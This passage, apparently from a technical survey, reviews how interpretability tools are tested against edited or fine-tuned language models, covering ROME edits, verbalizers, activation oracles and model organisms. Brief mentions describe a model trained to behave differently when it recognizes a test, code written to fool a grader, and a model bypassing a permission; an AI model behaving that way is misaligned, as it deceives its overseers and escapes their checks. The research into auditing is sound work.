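They also built an editor that plans the new values for a group of related facts together and rejects edits that look likely to fail. On Llama 3 8B, it scored between 58% and 73% on the five ripple measures, while the best earlier method on each measure scored between 49% and 69%.

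Such scores are hard to compare across papers because *RippleEdits* results often cover only the edits that succeeded, and that set differs from model to model. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), for example, the number of edits behind each score ranges from 18 to 99 out of 100, and the paper warns against comparing scores without accounting for this.

### Why ripples are an incomplete answer key

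A list of ripple effects can be a wrong answer key for an interpretability tool, because the edited model may not show those effects. The results above show that after an edit that moves Messi to Inter Miami, the model often doesn't link him to Major League Soccer. A tool that still shows him in the French league may therefore be describing the model correctly.

When an edited model fails to give the new answer, it may not give the old one either. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures for each of several combinations of model and editing method. After ROME edits, the model repeated the old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of the failures. In the rest, it declined to answer, gave another wrong answer or produced unrelated text. A tester who assumes that every fact takes either its old or its new value will misjudge a tool that correctly reports a different value.

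Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for something that predicts which consequences a model will pick up. For an original fact x and a related fact y, they computed

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

where q is a question, a is the model's answer to it before the edit, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to move the weights to make that answer more likely. If an editor took a small step η∇P(aₓ | qₓ), the probability of the other answer would change by about η times the dot product of the two gradients. Facts with similar gradients should therefore move together. ROME doesn't take such a step, but the measure still tracked how well edits spread, with a correlation of up to 0.85. For facts that should stay the same, there was no significant correlation. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they have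 not shown that gradient similarity causes the ripples.

They also examined edits that spread wrongly or barely spread at all. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the plain and negated statements were very similar. A model might also answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic" when asked which language he speaks. In a model that handles both Chinese and English, edits made in one language barely carried over to the other, and the gradients for the two languages had almost nothing in common.

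Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested negation on a larger scale, with nine editing methods and four datasets. One edit changed the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited models then said "English" whether the prompt ended in "is" or "is not". These are the results for Llama 3 8B, given as the range across the nine methods:

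| Dataset | New answer after "is" | New answer after "is not" |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 96–98% | 67–77% |
| ZsRE | 94–96% | 83–89% |
| MQuAKE | 78–97% | 52–65% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65–78% | 4–8% |

The researchers also inserted negated facts. Llama 3 gave the answer that the edit had negated, such as English after an edit stating that someone's native language was not English, on 76% to 86% of the Multi-CounterFact edits. In another test, the researchers prompted models to label the new statement true or false. After Multi-CounterFact edits made with an editor called MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B gave the new answer 93.4% of the time but labeled the corresponding statement true only 37.3% of the time.

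Liu and colleagues conclude that the editing methods create a shortcut from the subject's name to the new word without using the meaning of the sentence. This fits most of their results, but Wiki-CounterFact is a clear exception to their statement that every method collapses on every dataset. A language model may also answer as if "not" were missing when the fact is unedited, so a tester should ask the unedited model the negated question too.

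An edit can also be shallow because it works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues point out that ROME needs separate edits for "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "The landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle." The update applies strongly only when the model processes the subject's name, because that is where the key k\* occurs. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, GPT-2 writes about Rome when a prompt names the tower, but it can still write about the Colosseum when a prompt is about Rome and doesn't name the tower.

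A model edited to output that Messi plays for Inter Miami may still give Paris Saint-Germain when the prompt is worded differently. "The model believes Messi plays for Inter Miami" is therefore too loose a description of what the edit achieves, so the tester should run the interpretability tool on exactly the texts used to measure the model's answers.

Existing tests miss many consequences of an edit. RippleEdits covers only facts within two steps of the subject or object, and Cohen and colleagues note that it doesn't check, for instance, whether a new capital for France alters the population of Poland. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) looked for damage among facts that the model represents similarly, whether or not they are logically linked. Even the best existing editor severely affected 16.51% of unrelated facts.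 The researchers also found that a single ROME edit usually had little effect on the model's predictions of other facts, while 50 edits did great damage. A tester who uses ROME should therefore start each edit from a fresh copy of the original model.

### Scoring the tool against the edited model

The list of ripple effects is still useful if the tester treats it as a set of predictions about the model and checks them before scoring the tool. This takes three steps:

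1. Sort the related facts into those that must change, those that must not change and those that the edit leaves undetermined.
2. Put the corresponding questions to the model before and after the edit, and record how its answers changed.
3. Run the tool on the same questions and score its reports against the model's answers.

If an edit changes Messi's club, his league, his teammates and the club's country must also change, but his birthplace and date of birth must stay the same. The edit doesn't determine which country he lives in, since a new club makes a move likely but doesn't require one. It also doesn't determine his salary or his closest friends. Sorting facts this way can introduce errors. Huang and colleagues checked the groups of related facts that their method had built for 200 RippleEdits edits, and found that 92.5% of the groups had no wrong or conflicting entries.

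Suppose a tester asks 50 questions and gets the following results. The counts are invented for illustration.

| Group | Questions | Model's answer changed | Report changed where the answer did | Report changed where the answer did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must change | 20 | 12 | 11 of 12 | 1 of 8 |
| Must not change | 20 | 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 15 |
| Undetermined | 10 | 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 |

A tester who scores the tool against logic leaves out the undetermined facts. The tool's report changed for 12 of the 20 facts that must change and stayed the same for 15 of the 20 that must not, for a total of 27 out of 40 (68%), which looks mediocre. Scored against the model's answers, the tool was right on 18 of the first 20, 18 of the second 20, and 8 of the 10 undetermined facts, for a total of 44 out of 50 (88%).

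Suppose a rival tool ignores the model's internals. This tool is a language model that has learned of the edit, perhaps from a file name, and works out what ought to follow. It changes its report on all 20 facts that must change and on no others, so it scores 40 out of 40 when graded against logic, but only 12, 15 and 6, or 33 out of 50 (66%), when graded against the edited model. Grading against logic would therefore rank the two tools in the wrong order.

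The most informative questions are the 13 on which the edited model didn't follow logic. Eight answers should have changed but did not, and five changed but should not have. The first tool was right on 11 of these questions and the rival on none. The main reason to sort the facts is to identify these questions, which a well-informed guesser would get wrong. The same table also serves as a manipulation check. If the model had changed only 2 of the 20 answers that must change, the edit would have been too shallow for most purposes.

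The counts treat all changes as equal, but a full score should also check whether the new report matches the model's new answer. If the model's answer for Messi's league goes from the French league to the Spanish one, a report that changes to Major League Soccer is still wrong.

This scoring rule suits reports about what the model will output. To test a tool that describes the information in one layer, one needs a separate measurement at that layer, such as a probe.

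Step 2 requires a way to tell whether the model's answer changed. The usual tests of editing methods do this poorly because they compare the edited model's answer with a reference answer from a dataset. Liu and Xu later studied this problem with other colleagues in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026). They gave an unedited Llama 3 8B model 2,000 questions from the standard ZsRE dataset, and only about 33% of its responses agreed with the reference answers. An edited model that gives a wrong answer may therefore have given the same wrong answer before the edit. When the test supplied each correct token before the model predicted the next, the unedited model still got 37.6% of tokens right on questions where its own response disagreed with the reference. Earlier tokens can make later ones easy to guess, as "Massachusetts" does for "Institute of Technology",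 whatever the question was.

They propose comparing the edited model with the original instead, using the probabilities that each assigns to possible next tokens. One such measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(w) ln(p(w) / p′(w))

where p(w) is the probability of token w before the edit and p′(w) the probability after it. Suppose the original model gives Rosario a probability of 0.9 and Buenos Aires 0.1 as Messi's birthplace, and the edited model gives 0.6 and 0.4. The top answer is still Rosario, so a test that checks only the top answer finds no change, but D is about 0.23. If a tool's reading for Rosario weakens after this edit, it has picked up a real change.

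### Does a successful edit confirm where a fact is stored?

Some interpretability tools output a location instead of an answer. *Causal tracing*, which Meng and colleagues used to choose where to edit, identifies the layers and tokens that carry the information about a fact. The researcher runs the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", then runs it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, so that the model no longer outputs "Seattle". In a third run, the researcher keeps the noise but restores some of the original activations. If the model outputs "Seattle" again, the layers and tokens where activations were restored carry the information.

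In GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts. Restoring the activation at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from MLP layers. Meng and colleagues then found that edits to the middle MLP layers worked best on average, and took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

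Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing and editing results agree for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited each one with ROME at various layers. If a fact's location matters for editing, edits should work better at layers with a strong tracing effect for that fact. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

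Part of the reason may be that there was little variation left to explain. ROME achieved 99% of the maximum possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and several other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. It helped most when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, a task that closely resembles causal tracing.

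These results show that a successful edit at a location identified by causal tracing is weak evidence that the tracing is right, because edits at many other locations would have succeeded too. The tracing could still be accurate. Hase and colleagues think it reveals where information travels during the computation, and that an edit at one layer can override what the model has gathered at others. The experiments cover short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the results might differ for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

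A before-and-after test of a localization tool can avoid this problem by starting with the edit. If the tester writes a new fact into layer 6, the tool's map should show the new answer first appearing at layer 6 or later. If the tester edits the same fact at layer 13 in a fresh copy of the model, the answer should first appear at layer 13 or later. This test is nearly circular for causal tracing, since ROME chooses v\* so that the model gives the new answer when the edited layer outputs v\*. It is more informative for a tool that works differently, such as one that ranks layers by gradients.

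### The marks an edit leaves

A tool that examines weights can also respond to the edit itself. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed that the new object can often be recovered from the edited matrix. They trained some of a model's unedited weights to output that object when the edited matrix was in place. The input was always the same five meaningless tokens, so the prompt could not hint at the fact. With 600 edits for training, accuracy on new ROME edits was 99.4% for GPT-2 XL, 96.5% for Llama 3 8B and 91.2% for Qwen2.5 7B. It was only slightly lower for kinds of relation absent from training.

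The researchers could also undo edits without knowing what they were. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered by size. ROME adds a rank-one matrix, and in GPT-2 XL the added matrix was nearly parallel to the largest term in the sum (a similarity of 0.98). Dropping up to 15 of the largest terms from the edited matrix restored the original answer for up to 94% of edits in GPT-2 XL, 80% in Llama 3 and about 63% in Qwen2.5. The same approach can distinguish edited matrices from unedited ones.

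A tester who wants to check the reversal relation should still restore a saved copy of the weights, because removing the largest terms is inexact and removes other things too. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse chosen edits while keeping the rest. On GPT-2 XL with ROME edits, removing the largest terms outright preserved the model's answers for only 21% of the edits that should have stayed, while shrinking selected entries within those terms preserved 74%.

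Because of these marks, a tool could pass a simple before-and-after test without reading the fact. It might report that something about Messi has changed because one matrix has an unusually large rank-one component. It might even name Inter Miami without connecting the club to Messi. Youssef and colleagues trained models that could name an edit's new object, and they attribute much of this success to the edit making that object far too probable. Facts learned in ordinary training probably don't stand out in this way, so a tool's accuracy on ROME edits may overstate its accuracy on those facts.

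Well-chosen sham edits can expose such a tool. Besides the copy in which Messi moves to Inter Miami, the tester can prepare one in which he moves to Porto and another in which the Norwegian striker Erling Haaland moves to Inter Miami. All three copies have the same kind of mark in the same matrix, so a tool that only detects editing gives the same report for each. A tool that reads only the new object can't distinguish Messi's move to Miami from Haaland's. The tester can also use ROME to make a fourth copy, writing in the club that the model already gives for Messi, to see how the tool responds to an edit that should change no answers. If the fact is new, as when researchers fine-tune a model on texts about invented people, there is no old answer to override, but the extra training can still leave marks.

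## Do tools that describe activations in words report what was trained into the model?

Verbalizers describe another model's activations in words. If a verbalizer correctly reports that a subject model links the Eiffel Tower to Paris, the information may have come from the subject's activations or from the verbalizer's own training. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by fine-tuning the subject model on texts about invented people, which teaches it facts that no other model has learned, such as an invented person's favorite food.

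### From activations to sentences

The simplest method, Patchscopes, requires no training. Suppose the subject model has processed a sentence about Paris. The researcher takes its activation at one token, runs a second copy of the model on a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and replaces one of the copy's activations with the subject's. The copy then completes the prompt as if it had computed that activation itself. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual scoring method, in which researchers insert the activation at each layer of the copy in turn. They count the answer as correct if it appears in any of the outputs, so a copy with 32 layers gets 32 attempts.

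Other methods train the verbalizer. In 2024 Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about activations, along with a set of conversations to train on. In each conversation the assistant follows a standing instruction, such as "talk like a pirate". The verbalizer receives activations from the conversation and a question, for example about the assistant's tone, and training adjusts its weights so that it gives the known answer.

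Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training to about a million examples. They added seven yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a review is positive, and a task of predicting the words just before or after the tokens whose activations the oracle receives. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the subject model. Its prompt contains one placeholder token per activation, followed by a question. Early in the oracle's own computation, the activation h at each placeholder becomes

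h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where v is the activation from the subject. If h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 20), then ‖h‖ is 5 and v/‖v‖ is (0, 1), so h′ = (3, 9). Doubling v changes nothing, because the formula keeps only its direction, which matters for tests that vary the strength of an edit.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions with known answers. If z is the verbalizer's description of an activation h, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt to rebuild h from z, training adjusts both halves to minimize the average of

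‖h − AR(z)‖²

over many activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstructions explain. A score of 0 is no better than always returning the average activation, and 1 is perfect. They first fine-tuned both halves on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text up to each token, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Training on reconstruction then raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

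This training rewards any description from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation, whether or not the description is true. The central objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) is that a sentence can contain enough information to single out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. (A later section describes NLAs trained from false descriptions.) Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ruled out one extreme version of the problem, in which the descriptions are a private code between the two halves. When they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor relies mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. They also deleted single statements from descriptions. On average, deleting a true statement hurt reconstruction more than deleting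 a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which statements were false.

Better reconstruction doesn't always make descriptions more useful either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Every score they tracked improved early in training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written or which technique the model might be using on a math problem. Bazzani and Mossing point out that a verbalizer could satisfy the training objective by repeating the subject's input text word for word.

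### Recovering the text and guessing the rest

All kinds of verbalizers may do something similar. Suppose the subject processes the words "United States" and a researcher asks the verbalizer which currency the country uses. The activations need only carry the country's name, because the verbalizer can supply "dollar" itself. It recovers the input text from the activations and answers using facts stored in its own weights, which researchers call *text inversion*. Its answers will be right whenever both models store the same facts, as they usually do because most verbalizers start out as copies of the subject.

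To find out how much this could explain, Li and colleagues ran a *text-only baseline*. They gave the text and the question to an ordinary copy of the model, without any activations. The six tasks came from earlier work on verbalizers and included naming a country's currency, an athlete's sport and a star's constellation. These are the average scores, where 1 would mean that every answer was right:

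| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On Llama, the trained verbalizer did better than the baseline on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and worse on matching a dish to its country (0.45 against 0.58). Small gaps like these are hard to interpret because an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, and the untrained copy tended to give longer replies.

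Li and colleagues then checked whether the activations contain enough of the text to answer the questions. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations at layer 15. They gave the reconstructions and the questions to an ordinary Llama, whose scores on the six tasks again averaged 0.64. Reconstructing the text from a single activation worked less well, but still matched Patchscopes on about half the tasks. A good score on these six tasks therefore can't rule out that verbalizers work by text inversion, though these results don't prove that they do.

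### Invented people

A better test needs facts that the subject knows and the verbalizer doesn't. Li and colleagues created these by fine-tuning the subject on biographies of, and interviews with, invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a country of origin and a favorite food. There were three versions of this dataset, called PersonaQA. In the first, the attributes fit the names, as if someone called Maria Silva came from Brazil. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. In the third, both the names and the attributes were made up. The verbalizer had no training on any of them. For country of origin, the scores with Llama were:

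| Attributes | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the names | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Shuffled | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Wholly invented | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The verbalizer scored 0.72 on the countries of people it had never encountered, twice the baseline, but the second and third rows show that this score depended on clues in the names. The score collapsed when the names no longer indicated the answers. When the verbalizer read the model trained on shuffled attributes, its answers matched the original attributes better than the ones this model had learned, so they did not reflect how fine-tuning had changed the model's knowledge.

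Patchscopes got some of the shuffled attributes right, scoring 0.24 on favorite sport and 0.27 on favorite board game. Li and colleagues attribute this to luck. There are few common sports and board games, and Patchscopes makes an attempt at every layer.

A verbalizer could score 0 even if it reads activations correctly. The activations may not have contained the fact, since a model can store a fact in its weights and retrieve it only when a question requires it. Or the verbalizer may have been unable to produce a made-up word it had never seen. Li and colleagues therefore also ran the test in reverse, training the verbalizer, but not the subject, on the invented people. A verbalizer that reported only information from the subject's activations would then score 0. The two methods scored between 0.12 and 0.50 (0.12 to 0.45 for the trained verbalizer alone).

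In a third arrangement, both models learned the invented facts. These are the ranges over the six attributes, with the averages in brackets:

| Who knows the facts | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Subject only | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.15–0.33 (0.24) | 0.18–0.47 (0.35) |
| Verbalizer only | 0.12–0.45 (0.27) | 0.24–0.50 (0.37) |

The first row comes from a version with fewer people and more possible answers, so the other two rows are the fairest to compare. Teaching the facts to the subject as well as the verbalizer did not improve the results.

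Across the original test and its reverse, the verbalizer gave correct answers when it contained the facts itself, but not when only the subject did. Each test counters an alternative explanation of the other's result. The failure in the original test might have meant that the facts were missing from the subject's activations, but in the reverse test they were certainly missing and the verbalizer still answered correctly. The reverse test alone would show only that a verbalizer sometimes adds facts it contains, which is compatible with its also reading the subject well.

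The scores in the reverse test probably include some guessing. In the larger dataset that Li and colleagues used to train the verbalizer, each attribute had at most ten possible values, so choosing one at random would score about 0.1. But the subject had never seen these made-up words, so even a correct guess among them drew on the verbalizer's training.

The evidence comes from question answering with models of about 8 billion parameters. It is also unclear how much information about the facts the subject's activations contained. A linear probe trained directly on those activations scored only 0.18 to 0.38, hardly better than the verbalizers did when both models knew the facts. So the original test may have been harder than it looks, but this doesn't help explain the reverse test.

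### Do activation oracles do better?

Karvonen and colleagues replied to this result in their study of activation oracles. They rebuilt the shuffled version of PersonaQA with 100 people and fine-tuned four subject models on it. They had trained each oracle only on activations from the original model. The subject model's input was only "My name is" followed by a name, and the oracle had to answer questions about that person, such as their favorite food. With the three open-weight subject models, an untrained copy answered about 5% of the questions correctly and the fully trained oracle about 14%. With Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle reached 35%.

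Because the attributes were shuffled, recovering the name from the activations doesn't help much, so the improvement suggests that the oracles read something the fine-tuning put there. Part of the improvement could still come from better guessing, since training teaches an oracle to give short, plausible answers, and some of these will be right by chance. A tester can measure the guessing by asking the oracle the same questions about the original model, where any correct answers must be guesses because that model has never encountered these people.

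The 14% score is hard to judge because nobody knows what a perfect reader would score. Some attributes occurred only three to five times, too few to train a probe for comparison. The subjects' knowledge was also brittle. They answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but did little better than chance when the researchers rephrased the questions as yes-or-no. A tester who used only open questions as the manipulation check would have missed this. Haiku's higher score of 35% may also reflect how the subject learned the facts, or differences in how its oracle was trained. The range of training tasks doesn't seem to be the reason, since Haiku's oracles scored about the same with every training mix.

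An oracle can pick up text inversion from its training data. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that many LatentQA questions reward little besides this, because they ask about details of the prompt. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a subject model's written reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle had to answer it from activations on the first part alone. On their own benchmark, where 0 is chance, this change raised the score from 0.24 to 0.31, and further changes raised it to 0.44.

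They also found a task on which even the original oracle beat a text-only baseline. The question was why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Given activations from the last 50 tokens, the oracle averaged 2.10 out of 5, more than Qwen3-8B itself achieved with the full text. With only the last activation it averaged 1.26. So the amount of activation data a tester supplies can decide whether a tool appears to add anything. (Their oracles also tended to answer "No" by default, a calibration problem that a later section takes up.)

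### Identical text, different models

The strongest evidence against text inversion comes from applying one tool to several edited models as they process the same text. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did this in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, using models fine-tuned to play Taboo, a game in which the model hints at a secret word without saying it. They made three copies of each of four open-weight models, one each for the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". They used the NLAs already published for the original models, without further training.

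The researchers looked at positions where the text was identical for all three copies and contained none of the secret words. The NLA named the copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of these positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. A verbalizer that only reconstructed the text would have given the same answer for all three copies. This is close to an ideal before-and-after test, because the text and the tool stay fixed and each copy serves as a sham edit for the other two.

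Taboo models may be an unusually easy case for verbalizers, which did so badly with invented people. The tools differ between the two tests, but so do the edits. A Taboo model relies on its secret word in every conversation about the game, and its training consists of little else, so the word probably leaves a strong trace in the activations. A fact about one person matters only when that person comes up. The secret words are also ordinary words already in the verbalizer's vocabulary.

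The control with other copies' words is important. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied the same NLAs to 20 Taboo copies of each model, this time to describe how each copy's activations differed from the original model's. For most copies, the NLA named the hidden word far more often than it named that word for other copies. But it often named "book", and to a lesser extent "song", for all of them, so its high score on the copy hiding "book" is poor evidence that it read the word from that copy.

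They also measured how well an NLA still reconstructs activations after fine-tuning, which a tester can do without knowing what the fine-tuning taught. Reconstruction got little worse on the Taboo copies of the two smallest models. For copies of Llama 3.3 70B, the share of variance explained fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts about the game. The original NLA was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been extensively retrained on code. If reconstruction fails in this way, a strange description may be due more to the mismatch between tool and model than to the edit.

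Many states that auditors care about are present only some of the time, unlike a secret word, which stays the same in every conversation. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add the sign § to its answer whenever it recognized a test. They found that activation oracles built on the original model could not reliably predict when the sign would appear.

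### Blind spots from training on the edited model

If a tool works less well on an edited model, it seems natural to retrain it on that model. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can make matters much worse. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with one of five secret words. Then they trained an oracle on activations from each copy, using the same questions and answers for all of them, and asked the oracles to name the secret words. For copies that readily gave hints and had trained on nothing but the game, the results were:

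| Oracle trained on | Exact word recovered | Word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The fall from 94% to 71% could be a general loss from training on an unusual model, but the further fall to 35% is specific to the word. For instance, the oracle trained on the "leaf" copy gave "leaf" a lower probability than it gave most of the other secret words when it read the copies hiding them. Bersia and Gaintseva then made a copy with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon". The "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while the "moon" oracle did the reverse. The blind spot therefore depends on the oracle's training, not on which model it reads.

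The activations still contained the secret word, since the oracle trained on the original model could name it. The word was also still present inside the retrained oracle, where a linear probe on one of the late layers identified it far more often than chance. Such a probe may partly detect which copy the activations came from rather than the word itself, a limitation that Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge for their probes of the subjects. The retrained oracle's preference for the right word weakened mostly in its later layers. Removing the changes that training had made to layers 18 to 23 restored the word's probability more than any other removal that the researchers tried.

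A likely explanation is that the secret word left a trace in all of the oracle's training activations, but the right answers never depended on it. An oracle that learned to ignore the trace would have done no worse in training. The effect was much smaller for copies that refused to discuss the secret, and all the oracles did worse on those copies. The experiments cover one small model and five words.

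A before-and-after test should keep the tool frozen. If the tester retrains it on the edited model, the two reports come from different tools, and a word may be missing because of the retraining rather than the edit. Retraining a tool for every new version of a model creates a related problem, because the tool may learn to overlook what is new and constant in that version.

### Predicting what a change to the prompt will do

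All these tests check whether a tool can name something that the activations may contain. Auditors often want to know why a model did something, and a description is useful for this only if it helps them predict what the model would have done in other circumstances. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a large test of whether descriptions help with such predictions, using an automated system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

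CHIVE looks for odd behavior in real user conversations. An AI agent then edits the prompt in various ways and samples 30 new responses to each version. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a short program containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`, and its response gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. This mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses to the original prompt, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, so the original names had caused the mistake.

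Each experiment yields a claim that a particular edit would change the behavior. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims are hard to dismiss, because each began as a hypothesis that the agent thought worth testing. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims, either from the transcript alone or with up to five calls to a tool that reads the subject model's activations. The tools were an activation oracle, an NLA and a sparse autoencoder, and the subject models were Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B.

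None of the tools improved on the transcript alone. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the claims, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to optimize the prompts and settings for each tool. Opus did use the tools' output, which sometimes helped and sometimes misled it. The output nearly always mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, but these were usually visible in the transcript anyway, and the output didn't connect them. For true claims, the NLA's descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

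Bazzani and Mossing obtained a similar result with a simpler test. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark next to the correct option, then one with the mark next to a wrong option. When the model answered the last question incorrectly, a judge had to tell from the NLA's description whether the mark had caused the error. The researchers checked this by removing the mark and asking the question again. Scores rose early in training and then stopped improving, whichever changes to the NLA the researchers tried. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

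The same researchers did find that Qwen3-8B was usually better at judging a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essayist's native language from NLA descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself. This was true for almost all of the 32 ways they phrased each question. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so the information was in the text, and the descriptions helped a weak reader more than they would have helped a strong one. The baseline therefore depends on the choice of reader, and CHIVE used very strong readers. The result also doesn't rule out text inversion, because the verbalizer may have reconstructed the text and inferred the writer's age from it, just as Opus did from the real text. The researchers did not change what the subject knew, so its knowledge and the verbalizer's remain hard to separate.

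Karvonen and colleagues caution that some effects of prompt edits may be impossible to predict without trying them, so nobody knows how much the tools could improve on the CHIVE result. They also note that the activations may contain the connection between cause and behavior in a form that current tools miss, or that finding it may require access to the model's weights. In a blog post about the study, they add that most of the behaviors were simple, such as coding mistakes, while auditors tend to use these tools on more elaborate behavior, such as code written to fool a grader. Auditors also often ask what the model believed at the time, which is a different question from what caused its behavior.

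In practice, however, the two questions are hard to separate. If an NLA indicates that a model regarded bypassing a permission as legitimate, this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed it had it regarded doing so as illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such causal conclusions as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations. They also point out that most published audits don't show what a careful reader would have concluded from the transcript alone, so nobody can tell how much the tool contributed.

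The same kinds of tool had clearly helped in earlier studies, where auditors had to find a behavior that researchers had added by narrow fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues think the tools helped more there because what the auditors had to find stood out. In a Taboo model, the secret word is active even though it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can look for concepts that seem out of place. But Gemma misread the program because of two parameter names in the prompt, and a description that mentioned them would not have looked unusual.

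## Can tools find a behavior added by narrow fine-tuning, and does that success generalize?

How much a behavior added by narrow fine-tuning stands out to an interpretability tool depends heavily on how the researchers did the training.

### How researchers make a model organism

A *model organism* is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known unusual behavior, often called a quirk. They usually take a finished language model, train a copy of it on material about the quirk, and keep the original. This gives a tester a before-and-after pair, M and M′, along with a description of what the training should have changed. The training material usually takes one of three forms:

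- In *transcript distillation*, the model trains on conversations in which an assistant displays the quirk. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used 3,000 such conversations per quirk, plus 3,000 ordinary ones.
- In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, the model trains on invented documents that describe the quirk. Sheshadri and colleagues generated 40,000 per quirk, reporting on fictional evaluations in which researchers had observed it. A model that trains on them starts to behave as they describe.
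- In *direct preference optimization* (DPO), the model trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used pairs about cake baking that differ in a single fact, such as an oven temperature of 450°F instead of 350°F.

Unlike a ROME edit, which rewrites one chosen matrix, fine-tuning can change weights throughout the model, and the researchers don't decide where.

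### Reading the difference in activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, built a diffing tool called the activation difference lens. It works as follows:

1. Run M and M′ on 10,000 samples of web text that have nothing to do with the quirk.
2. At each of the first five tokens, subtract M's activation in the middle layer from that of M′, and average the result over all samples.
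3. Put the average difference into words with the logit lens or Patchscopes.
4. Steer M′ with the average difference while it answers 20 unrelated prompts, using the largest strength that keeps its answers coherent.

Suppose training changes the activation by (2, 1) on one text and by (2, −1) on another. The average change is (2, 0). Averaging tends to cancel the changes that depend on the text, leaving the change that training made to the activations on every text.

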